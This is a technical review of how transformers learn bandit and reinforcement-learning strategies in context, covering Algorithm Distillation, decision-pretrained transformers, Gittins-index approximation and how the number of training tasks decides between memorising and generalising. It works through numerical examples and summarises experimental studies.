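The Gittins index also gives each arm a single number, based on a comparison with a machine that pays a fixed amount λ per pull. The index is the λ at which an agent would be indifferent between using that machine forever and pulling the uncertain arm at least once more, with the option of switching to the machine later. Because of that option, an uncertain arm has an index above its expected payout. Choosing the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward if the prior is correct, the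 arms are independent and there is no final pull.

Suppose that arm 1 has won 6 times in 10 pulls and arm 2 has won 2 times in 4.

| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (highest posterior mean) | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 | 3/6 = 0.5 | Arm 1 |
| UCB, t = 14 | 0.6 + 0.727 = 1.327 | 0.5 + 1.149 = 1.649 | Arm 2 |
| Thompson sampling | best with probability 33/52 | best with probability 19/52 | Arm 2 about 36.5% of the time |
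| Gittins index, γ = 0.9 | about 0.64 | about 0.60 | Arm 1 |

If a transformer pulls arm 2 once, we learn little, since UCB and Thompson sampling can both do that. But a transformer outputs a probability for each arm, and researchers can read it directly. A probability near 1 for arm 2 points to UCB, one near 0.365 to Thompson sampling, and one near 0 to the greedy rule or the Gittins index. (Those two separate as γ approaches 1, because information then becomes more valuable and the Gittins choice eventually switches to arm 2.)

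Many histories do little to distinguish these algorithms. If arm 2 had 2 wins in 10 pulls, the two UCB bonuses would be equal, so UCB and the greedy rule would both pick arm 1, and Thompson sampling would pick it about 96% of the time. A total score averages over all the histories that occur in play, including many like this one.

Even the useful history doesn't rule out every alternative to Thompson sampling. A noisy greedy rule that picks arms in proportion to exp(posterior mean / 0.151) also chooses arm 2 about 36.5% of the time. Multiplying every count by ten distinguishes the two rules. With 60 wins in 100 pulls of arm 1 and 20 in 40 of arm 2, arm 2 is much less likely than before to be the better arm, so Thompson sampling picks it only about 14% of the time, while the noisy greedy rule still picks it about 34% of the time.

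The name "UCB" also covers many versions of the algorithm. If the bonus were less than about 24% of its usual size, UCB would pick arm 1 in the original history. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which uses UCB as a benchmark for language models, sets the bonus constant to 1 as a heuristic. Anyone who claims that a network has learned UCB should therefore specify the bonus.

### Odd arms and even arms

In their Algorithm Distillation paper, Laskin and colleagues recorded UCB playing ten-armed bandits for 100 pulls and trained a transformer to predict its choices. During training, the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give reward 95% of the time. At test time, they reversed this to favour the even-numbered arms.

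The transformer did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed bandits. An RL² agent, which learned from reward instead of imitation, managed the familiar bandits but generalised worse to the reversed ones. The expert-distilled agent did poorly on both, though it beat random guessing on the familiar ones.

This is good evidence that the transformer did not just memorise which arms were good, because a network that had only learned "the good arms are odd" would have failed the test. But even arms were favoured about 5% of the time in training, and UCB tries every arm whatever its number, so the transformer had seen many examples of pulling even arms and returning to those that gave rewards.

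As with Wang and colleagues' linked arms, the weaker result for RL² may only reflect the structure of its training tasks, in which trying odd-numbered arms first usually led to higher reward. UCB ignores arm numbers, so a faithful imitation of it would too.

A "repeat what was rewarded" rule ignores them too. An agent that samples the arms until one gives a high reward and then stays with it would still do well after the reversal, without computing any bonus. It might even outscore UCB in such a short game, because UCB with the bonus used above spends much of the game rechecking poor arms. An arm that has had 5 pulls by the hundredth step still gets a bonus of about 1.36, which is more than the difference between a certain loss and a certain win. Laskin and colleagues scaled their scores so that random play was 0 and UCB was 1. These scores measure how much reward the transformer earned,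 but not whether it rechecked arms when UCB would have.

A model trained to imitate UCB can score at least as well as UCB and still learn a different algorithm. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models rewarded for imitating UCB often outperformed it. An analysis of their choices found that they used variants of UCB that could stop exploring an arm too early, after a few poor results. These variants raised average returns but could be less robust in the long run.

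### Training on the best arm

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on correct answers rather than on learning histories. They drew a bandit at random, generated a record of pulls, and trained the network to name the best arm, which they knew because they had created the bandit. The record need not come from a skilled player. In tasks with several states, they also gave the network a query state and trained it to name the optimal action there. They called the result a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT).

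The main bandit experiment with DPT used five arms with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and records of up to 500 pulls. When DPT has to make one choice from a fixed record, it takes the arm with the highest output probability. It did much better than picking the arm with the highest average so far, a method that a few lucky pulls can mislead, and it matched Thompson sampling. When DPT starts from an empty record, it samples each pull from its output probabilities. Its regret, the expected reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm, matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also coped with noise levels it had not seen in training.

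Lee and colleagues found it notable that the network explores although they never trained it to do so. The loss function explains why. For a record D, the loss is −log M(a* | D), where a* is the best arm and M(a | D) is the probability that the network gives to arm a. Many different bandits could have produced the same record, and they don't all have the same best arm. Averaged over those bandits, the loss is lowest when

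M(a | D) = P(arm a is the best | D).

Thompson sampling also picks arm a with this probability. In the worked history, arm 2 is the better arm with probability 19/52, so the training label after histories like this one is "arm 2" about 36.5% of the time. A well-trained network therefore outputs about 0.365 for arm 2. The network's apparent exploration comes from uncertainty about the label.

Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for MDPs, under strong assumptions. The network must fit the pretraining distribution exactly, and the posterior sampler it is compared with must use that distribution as its prior. Whoever collected the records must have chosen each action using only what the record showed at the time. If an expert who already knew the best arm had collected the worked history, then arm 1's ten pulls against arm 2's four would be evidence for arm 1, regardless of how often each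 arm won. When Lee and colleagues biased the training records towards expert choices, the network behaved less like Thompson sampling and more like a lower-confidence-bound rule, which subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it.

For MDPs, the theorem also requires changing the training method so that the network sees the actions it has already taken in the current episode. Posterior sampling draws one guess about the task and follows it for a whole episode, but a network that made a new guess at every step could keep switching plans. This problem doesn't arise in a bandit, where every episode is one pull.

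Another experiment shows that DPT does not copy the algorithm that collected its data. Lee and colleagues trained it on bandits whose rewards depended linearly on features shared by all the tasks, using data from a Thompson sampler that ignored this structure. DPT outperformed that sampler and came close to LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features as input, so it had evidently learned the structure from the training tasks. The regret guarantee also depends on the training tasks. It weakens as the test tasks become rarer in pretraining, and it does not hold for tasks that pretraining could never have produced.

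### Imitating the average expert

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, cover Algorithm Distillation and DPT with a single theorem. In their framework, one algorithm collects the records and an "expert" labels each step with a recommended action. The expert may know things that are hidden from the network, such as which task this is. With enough data and capacity, the network learns to imitate

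E[expert(a | full record, task) | record so far],

which is the expert's recommendation averaged over everything the network cannot see. In Algorithm Distillation the expert is the source algorithm, which sees nothing extra, so averaging changes nothing. In DPT the expert knows the best arm, and the average is Thompson sampling.

The theorem also limits how far the network's expected total reward can be from that of the averaged expert. Up to a constant, and with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

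T² √R · (√(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε),

where T is the number of steps, n is the number of training records, N measures the size of the class of networks, and ε measures how poorly the best network in the class fits the averaged expert. R measures how much the averaged expert's choices differ from those of the data collector. It equals 1 in Algorithm Distillation but can be enormous elsewhere. If the collector picks among five arms at random and the averaged expert always makes one definite choice, R is 5 to the power T. The theorem then promises nothing useful for any realistic amount of data, even if a trained network happens to do well.

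In their own DPT-style experiment, Lin and colleagues took half of the 100,000 records from Thompson sampling and half from random play, which keeps R at 2 or below. The bandits had five win-or-lose arms and lasted 200 pulls. UCB had lower regret than Thompson sampling on these bandits, yet the transformer's regret stayed close to Thompson sampling's. This is more informative than if the transformer had matched the best method, because there would be no particular reason for a network that had simply become good at bandits to perform only as well as Thompson sampling. In a second experiment, they trained a transformer on LinUCB's choices, and its performance was close to LinUCB's and better than Thompson sampling's. Both results compare totals rather than individual choices.

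Lin and colleagues also prove that suitable weights exist. For linear bandits, they construct a transformer that approximates LinUCB by running an accelerated form of gradient descent through its layers to estimate how the features predict reward. The number of layers grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls. Their trained networks had eight layers, and the experiments give no evidence that these networks work the way the construction does. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats what transformers can approximate and what training can find as separate questions.

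Researchers have since changed the training target again. Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, train a transformer to predict rewards. An ideal reward predictor would output 0.583 and 0.5 for the worked history, but these numbers alone don't determine whether the agent should explore. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* trains the network to predict Q-values from the record. The training program computes the Q-learning targets, and the paper explicitly avoids claiming that each attention layer performs a Q-learning update.

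### Training on reward alone

A network trained to maximise reward should not end up at Thompson sampling, which explores more than is worthwhile when there are many arms and little time. Its target is the Bayes-optimal policy, which for discounted bandits is the Gittins index. Petrov, Vyas and Janson, in *Transformers can reinforcement learn to approximate Gittins Index* (2024), tested this with a six-layer transformer of about half a million weights. They gave it no expert to imitate. The total rewards over 100 pulls, with win probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, were:

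| Arms | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Plain transformer | Symmetrised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

The symmetrised transformer can score slightly higher than the Gittins index because the scores in the table are undiscounted rewards summed over a fixed number of pulls, and the index is not exactly optimal for that objective.

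The plain transformer fell short because it favoured some arms over others. UCB, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index all treat arms alike when the prior does, so swapping the labels of two arms should swap the probabilities of choosing them. Petrov and colleagues enforced this by running the network on relabelled copies of each history and averaging the results. They also tried penalising asymmetry during training, without changing the architecture. The penalty brought the network close to the Gittins score with 5 or 10 arms, which shows that an ordinary transformer can represent a near-optimal policy. It did not help with 50 arms, where training was often unstable.

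Petrov and colleagues then compared individual choices, as recommended in the worked history. For two-armed bandits, they gave the network and the Gittins index the same histories and counted how often their choices differed, giving later differences less weight. The symmetrised network matched the index much more closely than the plain one. Both networks differed from the index more often when the two arms were poor. The researchers suggest that early wins make the next choice obvious, while a run of losses leaves it unclear.

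In a further test, they trained the network on arms whose win probabilities clustered around 0.5 (a Beta(10, 10) distribution) and evaluated it on probabilities near 0 or 1. Overall, it did about as well as a Gittins index computed with the same prior. Such extreme arms were very rare in training, but some probably appeared, since each training step used 5,000 bandits. When both arms were very good, the transformer did better than the index, which is optimal only on average over the prior. The network had apparently learned something slightly different from the Bayesian solution.

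### Looking for the Bayesian agent inside the network

In an earlier paper, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined internal states as well as behaviour. They used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, rather than transformers. They trained the bandit agents on reward over 20 pulls of two-armed bandits and compared them with an agent that used the Gittins index. By the end of training, the trained agents earned virtually the same reward as the Gittins agent. They compared rewards instead of choices because several policies can be equally optimal.

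To compare the agents' internal states, Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a consistent mapping takes each state of the second to a state of the first that produces the same outputs and makes matching transitions. The researchers gave both agents the same pulls and rewards, trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and measured the error in the translated states and in the outputs those states produced.

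Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate. The proposed explanation is that the LSTM carries the information the Bayesian agent uses, plus some it doesn't need. For example, a Bayesian agent predicting coin flips is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter, while the LSTM may be in a different state for each order. A translation can merge those LSTM states into one Bayesian state, but the reverse translation lacks the information to separate them again.

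The most useful control was a set of untrained networks, whose states in the bandit tasks often translated into Bayesian states about as well as those of trained networks. A large random recurrent network tends to give every history its own internal state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts of wins and pulls even though the network has learned nothing. Recovering these counts from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them. The output comparison is stronger evidence, but Mikulik and colleagues did not alter the internal states to see whether the choices changed.

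What an agent learns also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that ordinary meta-training produces agents that optimise only expected return, and that changing the training method can make them sensitive to risk or to unfamiliar situations. Training across many tasks therefore does not guarantee Bayes-optimal behaviour, which is the solution to one particular training problem.

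### When Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning compete

Suppose a network tracks the posterior mean of an arm, m = (w + 1)/(n + 2). After one more reward r, the new posterior mean is

m + (r − m)/(n + 3).

This is the one-state Q-learning update with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). Under either description, a win on arm 1 in the worked history raises its estimate from 7/12 to 8/13. The Bayesian description specifies what the estimate should be, and the Q-learning description gives one way to compute it, so it makes no sense to ask whether a network that carries out this step is "really" doing Bayesian inference or reinforcement learning.

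Inference and decision-making can also be split between a network and an ordinary program. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025), a separate transformer for each arm predicts that arm's rewards, and a program outside the networks chooses an arm by running Thompson sampling on the predictions. A DPT network, by contrast, outputs the probability of each choice and leaves only the random draw to outside code.

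The two descriptions conflict when they imply different choices or internal variables. Take a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5. Its estimate is about 0.42 after five wins followed by five losses, and about 0.58 after five losses followed by five wins. The Bayesian estimate for an arm with a constant win probability is 0.5 in both cases, so we can tell the two apart by changing the order of the results.

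Another test is whether the network's estimates reflect a prior. After 9 wins in 10 pulls, a Bayesian agent with Petrov and colleagues' Beta(10, 10) prior estimates the arm's win probability at 19/30, or about 0.63, whereas UCB uses the observed average of 0.9 in its score. If excellent arms were rare in training, a network that has learned the Bayesian solution should therefore take more pulls to assign an arm a high win probability. The size of this effect in a real network depends on the prior it learned, which in turn depends on whether pretraining covered a continuous range of bandits or just a few fixed ones.

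## How the number of training tasks decides between memorising and generalising

Most research on how pretraining shapes a network's prior uses prediction tasks, in which a transformer reads a series of examples and predicts the next one. These tasks involve no actions, exploration or reward, and the network's predictions don't affect which example comes next. But experimenters can vary the number of training tasks from a handful to about a million and calculate the best possible prediction exactly.

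### Two predictors and a coin

The best prediction depends on which tasks are considered possible. Suppose experimenters draw M training tasks from a task family and train on each equally often. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define a memorising predictor, which considers only those M tasks:

P_mem(next | C) = Σₘ p(m | C) · P(next | m, C), with p(m | C) ∝ P(C | m).

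Here C is the context and m runs over the training tasks. Their generalising predictor considers every task w in the family, weighted by the distribution p(w) from which the training tasks came:

P_gen(next | C) = ∫ p(w | C) · P(next | w, C) dw, with p(w | C) ∝ p(w) · P(C | w).

Both predictors use Bayes' rule and differ only in their prior. The memorising predictor is ideal task recognition. On average, no predictor does better than it on the training tasks, or better than the generalising predictor on tasks newly drawn from the family.

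Suppose there are two training coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4^(h−t) to 1. If a new coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are 4²⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one, and the memorising predictor puts the chance of another head at almost exactly 0.8. Sixty heads is five standard deviations below what the 0.8 coin should produce, but the 0.2 coin fits even worse, and the predictor's prior includes only these two coins. The generalising predictor, which has a uniform prior over all biases, gives (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.60.

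| Context | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 heads in 3 tosses | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 80 heads in 100 tosses | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 60 heads in 100 tosses | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 51 heads in 101 tosses | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The predictors nearly agree in the first three rows, so a network's output on short contexts or familiar coins shows very little about which predictor it resembles.

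The gap also closes as the number of training coins grows. Suppose there are ten coins, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the memorising predictor's answer is again about 0.60, because the coins at 0.55 and 0.65 share nearly all the weight. A network trained on those ten coins could therefore do well on new ones and still be a pure memoriser. To show that a network generalises, experimenters need a task family so large that the training tasks leave big parts of it uncovered.

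To measure memorisation, Wurgaft and colleagues compare a network's outputs h with both predictors, using a distance d between predictions:

r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M), relative distance = (r + 1)/2.

G and M are the outputs of the generalising and memorising predictors. The score is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising predictor. If the network's output after the 60 heads is 0.65 and d is the plain difference, the score is about 0.26. But an output of 0.3, which is far from both predictors, also scores 0 because it lies on the generalising predictor's side. The score is meaningful only together with the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report.

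### Thousands of regression problems

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed that training can produce something other than the memorising predictor, even though that predictor has the lowest achievable loss on the training tasks. In the experiments, each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The transformer reads up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y = w · x plus noise, and predicts each y from the pairs before it. The M training vectors come from a normal distribution, and each training sequence uses one of them.

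For this family both predictors have closed forms. The memorising predictor averages the stored vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the context:

w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

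where X and y collect the pairs seen so far. It stores no tasks at all.

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences at each value of M. Up to about 64 tasks, its error matched the memorising predictor's, and it predicted excellently on the training vectors but poorly on new ones. As M grew further, the transformer approached ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did, and was far more accurate on new vectors. This rules out the explanation from the ten coins, in which a memoriser looks general because its stored tasks fill the space.

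The threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of additional data reverses. Below roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 to 32,768), training on more sequences per task made the network more like the memorising predictor. Above that range, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the network had already trained on about 3,900 sequences per task, so it had many opportunities to memorise them.

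Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had only a blurred memory of its training vectors. They replaced each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a small cloud of vectors and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this predictor. They also tested the transformer on vectors halfway between two training vectors. With 2⁵ training tasks, it did as badly there as the memorising predictor, and with 2¹⁵ it did as well as ridge regression.

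The threshold roughly doubled each time the vectors' dimension doubled, from about 2¹⁴ at eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. This increase is slow given that the number of vectors needed to fill the space grows exponentially with dimension. A four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

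The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means only that the network departs from the Bayesian answer for its actual training tasks. Above the threshold, it comes close to the Bayesian answer for the whole family of tasks.

Some months earlier, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar progression in image classification. Kirsch and colleagues made new tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear map and shuffling the labels. With few tasks, the transformer classified images from training tasks correctly at once and did not improve within a sequence. With more tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on training tasks. With at least 2¹³ (8,192), it also improved on new ones, including scrambled pictures of clothing. Improvement in context therefore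 appeared before any ability to learn a new task. The study had no exact optimal predictor for comparison, though.

### Generalising first, memorising later

A network can generalise for a while and then stop, so the outcome depends on the length of training as well as the number of tasks. In Raventós and colleagues' runs below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorising predictor. With more tasks, this reversal came later.

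Wurgaft and colleagues studied this in three kinds of task: regression, classification, and drawing balls from urns, which is the coin example with more than two outcomes. In each, they varied the number of training tasks and training steps, and computed the networks' relative distance to the two predictors. More tasks moved the networks towards the generalising predictor. At intermediate numbers of tasks, more training moved them back towards the memorising one.

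Wurgaft and colleagues explain the choice between memorising and generalising as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it must store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Gradient training favours simple solutions at first, and the better fit outweighs the complexity only as training data accumulates. The researchers' formula, which has three free parameters, treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight that shifts during training. It predicted the networks' outputs very closely, including under conditions left out of the fitting. It also predicts that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

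A network that seems to be above the threshold may therefore not have trained long enough to start memorising. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer for four times as long and found the threshold unchanged, which is reassuring, but a hundredfold extension might still change it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports the same split in a simpler setting, where test loss rose during training with 10 training prompts but fell steadily with 100.

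### The circuits behind recognition and generalisation

The evidence so far comes from outputs, and a good fit to a weighted average of two predictors doesn't show that a network contains two mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the internals of a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, which are MDPs without actions or rewards. Each chain has ten states, and the next state depends only on the current one. A 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities defines each chain, and K, the number of chains in training, measures task diversity.

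Here generalising means estimating the table from the sequence. The network does this with an induction head, a pair of attention steps. In the first layer, each position copies the state before it. In the second, the network finds earlier positions whose copied state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. If the current state is 4, and state 7 followed three of its five earlier occurrences, the network gives state 7 a probability of about 0.6. Zisman and colleagues built almost the same lookup into their agents by hand.

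Memorising uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The network encodes each neighbouring pair of states as a vector λ, averages these vectors over the sequence, and decodes the average together with the current state sₙ:

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ).

The average φₙ is a task vector, a summary of which chain is running. Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserting it while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to chain B's table. Simple decoders trained on the task vectors recovered the probability of each training chain better than they recovered the transition statistics, as one would expect if the network uses the vector to look up a stored table.

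This work also splits the single threshold into two. The lower one, at about 94 chains, depends on which circuit develops faster during training. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorising takes longer as chains are added. Whichever circuit gets ahead receives more of the learning signal. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold. At 94 chains, some runs soon formed an induction head and others never did, depending on their random starting weights.

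The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to be a limit on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, the network generalises first and eventually memorises. Above 7,000, it should generalise indefinitely. A finite run can't confirm this, so the figure is extrapolated from how long memorisation took with fewer chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains memorised instead gives about 5,000. A storage limit would also fit Raventós and colleagues' finding that a smaller transformer had a lower threshold.

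A task vector is not proof of memorisation, because a task recognition head can generalise too. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network that could form task vectors but not an induction head. When the vector could hold about 100 numbers, enough for the full 10 × 10 table, and K was large, the network's loss on new chains approached that of the generalising predictor. With few chains, the same network memorised, even when the vector could hold the whole table. They found the same phases in the full transformer after forcing its second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence and giving it vectors about 100 numbers long. Researchers who find a compact task summary inside a reinforcement-learning transformer therefore still need to work out what the summary contains, or test the network on new tasks, to tell whether it generalises.

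### How far apart the training tasks are

A network trained on a million nearly identical tasks would learn little about the rest of the family. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of the tasks separately from their number. They again used linear regression, now with ten-dimensional task vectors of length 1, which are points on a sphere. They drew the training vectors only from a cap around a chosen pole, with half-angle φ between 15° and 180°. Every sequence had a new vector, so even a network trained on a narrow cap saw many distinct tasks.

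Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap but increasingly badly outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy data, the transition moved to about 135°. Changing the number of layers or dimensions did not move it.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere, so the result is less dramatic than "training on a subset" suggests. In three dimensions the same cap contains 75%, and the transition was still near 120°, so the share of tasks covered can't be the whole explanation. The result also fits poorly with the two-predictor picture. A Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap can never conclude that the vector lies outside it, however many distinct vectors it trained on. The transformers did better than that Bayesian outside the cap, so they generalised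 further than their training distribution justified.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks on different combinations of cap angle and number of tasks (4 to 2,048). The results fell into three regimes. Networks trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalised only inside it. Networks trained on many widely spread tasks generalised everywhere. An experimenter who drew test tasks only from the training region could easily mistake the second regime for the third, because both would give the same good result.

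Training on more tasks can also increase error. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention model on regression, where training and test vectors can favour different directions. When the two match well, error falls as the number of training tasks grows. When the test vectors point in directions that are weak in training, error can rise with every added task, because the model fits the training distribution more closely and that distribution is a poor guide to the test.

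### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The method carries over most directly. For a family of reinforcement-learning tasks, researchers can compare a reference agent that assumes only the training tasks are possible with one whose prior covers the whole family, and identify the contexts in which they choose differently. For a decision-pretrained transformer, both reference agents are posterior samplers with different priors. The warning about held-out tasks also carries over. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) classifies Laskin and colleagues' tests, in which only the rewards change, as generalisation within the training distribution.

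In a bandit version of the coin example, memorising and generalising agents can choose different arms because their estimates differ, or choose the same arm despite that difference. Suppose one arm paid out with probability 0.2 or 0.8 in training and has now won 6 times in 15 pulls, while another arm is known to pay out with probability 0.4. Losses on the first arm outnumber wins by three, so a memorising agent estimates its payout probability at 0.21, while a generalising agent estimates (6 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 0.41. If each picks the arm with the higher estimate, the memorising agent switches to the known arm and the generalising agent stays with the first. If the known arm had paid out with probability 0.6, both would have switched, and we couldn't have told from their choices that their estimates differed.

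In reinforcement learning, a memorising agent that recognises the wrong task may also never collect the evidence against its guess. Once it abandons the uncertain arm, no further pulls of that arm enter the context. In the prediction experiments, the coin keeps being tossed, so evidence against a wrong guess accumulates even if the network can't use it. None of the regression or Markov-chain experiments can measure this effect.

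The generalising predictor is also harder to define for MDPs because it needs a prior over the family of MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) argues that the field has no prior that would make pretraining useful across arbitrary MDPs, though the paper counts Duan and colleagues' randomly generated MDPs as a partial exception. Without an agreed prior, "generalises" has to mean generalising over the family of MDPs being studied.

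The numerical thresholds from regression also don't carry over to reinforcement learning. Studies of in-context reinforcement learning often use far fewer tasks than the thousands needed in regression. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses 15 goal positions for training and 5 for testing in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Yet Zisman and colleagues' agents found new goals in Dark Room after training on only 65. A strict memorising agent could not have done so, because its prior rules out a reward on any square that was never a goal. A small number of tasks may be enough there because the general rule, "go back to where the reward was", is so easy to learn that the transformer learns it before it memorises the training goals. If so, a low threshold suggests that the rule is simple, not that the learning algorithm is powerful. The kind of variety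 matters as well as the amount. For example, temporal-difference learning fails to emerge in some transformers when the features or transitions stay fixed across training tasks.

At least one large study has varied the number of training tasks in reinforcement learning itself. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) generated MDPs with random transitions and rewards, arranging the states so that an agent acting at random reaches the valuable ones exponentially rarely. The training sequences came from seven kinds of behaviour, including Q-learning, and at every step the network learned to predict the action of an oracle that knew the MDP. They report that the network learned new tasks when trained on at least 10,000 distinct MDPs, but could only recognise training tasks when trained on fewer. This is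 the same order of magnitude as the regression threshold, but the agreement may be a coincidence, given how much those thresholds vary with dimension and network size.

Wang, Shao and colleagues also found that agents that generalised more broadly took longer to adapt, and they recommend judging agents by the level they eventually reach rather than by their first few episodes. The prediction experiments suggest that this is because picking one chain out of a known set takes a shorter sequence than estimating a whole table. Similarly, Goddard and colleagues' networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on short contexts from their own cap. A benchmark that allows only a few episodes on tasks close to the training set will therefore tend to favour an agent that recognises tasks over one that can learn new ones.

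## Agents trained across many domains and tested on unseen tasks

Marks proposed testing whether an agent trained to reach a fixed spot can learn to collect keys and unlock boxes. Since then, several groups have trained much larger agents on more varied tasks and tested them on tasks left out of training. How close these tests come to his depends on how the new tasks differ from the training tasks, and on whether the agent improves at them or is good at them from the start.

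### AdA and AMAGO

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented AdA, a transformer that, like the recurrent agents of 2016, learned from reward across many tasks. AdA sees a simulated 3D world through first-person images. Each task has a goal and may have rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent must discover them by trying combinations. The world resets after each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, but the agent keeps its memory.

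The team trained AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks and tested it on 1,000 new ones from the same distribution. On over 80% of the new tasks, its score improved with more trials. Its median score on 30 further tasks that the team wrote by hand rose about as steeply as that of human players. The team reported first-trial scores separately, which shows how much of the final score came from experience within the task.

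Working out which objects combine is fairly similar to the keys and boxes case. But AdA practised this kind of discovery throughout training, and it receives the goal as an input, so it doesn't need rewards to discover the goal. The results rule out strict task recognition but not Bayesian inference over the task family. One handwritten task, Spacer Tool, requires using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in AdA's training world. Humans solved this task but AdA did not, as we would expect if its learning depended on the family of tasks it trained on. A single failure could have other causes, though.

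*AMAGO* (2023), by Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, and its 2024 successor AMAGO-2 belong to the same line of work, in which agents train by acting in environments. The largest tests of agents trained only on recordings come from another group.

### From 87 training tasks to 209

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) scaled up Algorithm Distillation to 87 tasks in four domains: simulated bodies such as walkers and pendulums (MuJoCo), a robot arm (Meta-World), a pair of robot hands (Bi-DexHands) and an industrial control problem (Industrial-Benchmark). They used artificial learning histories like those of Zisman and colleagues. Because the actions were continuous, they blended each demonstrator action with a random one and gradually reduced the random share.

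Vintix started poorly on its training tasks and climbed to nearly the demonstrators' level. It mostly failed on new tasks, and Polubarov and colleagues concluded that it could not yet handle significantly new ones. They show two examples each for the arm and the hands, scoring random play as 0 and the demonstrator as 1. Vintix reached 0.47 at unlocking a door and stayed at 0.31 at opening one inward. It was no better than random at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random on a task with a kettle.

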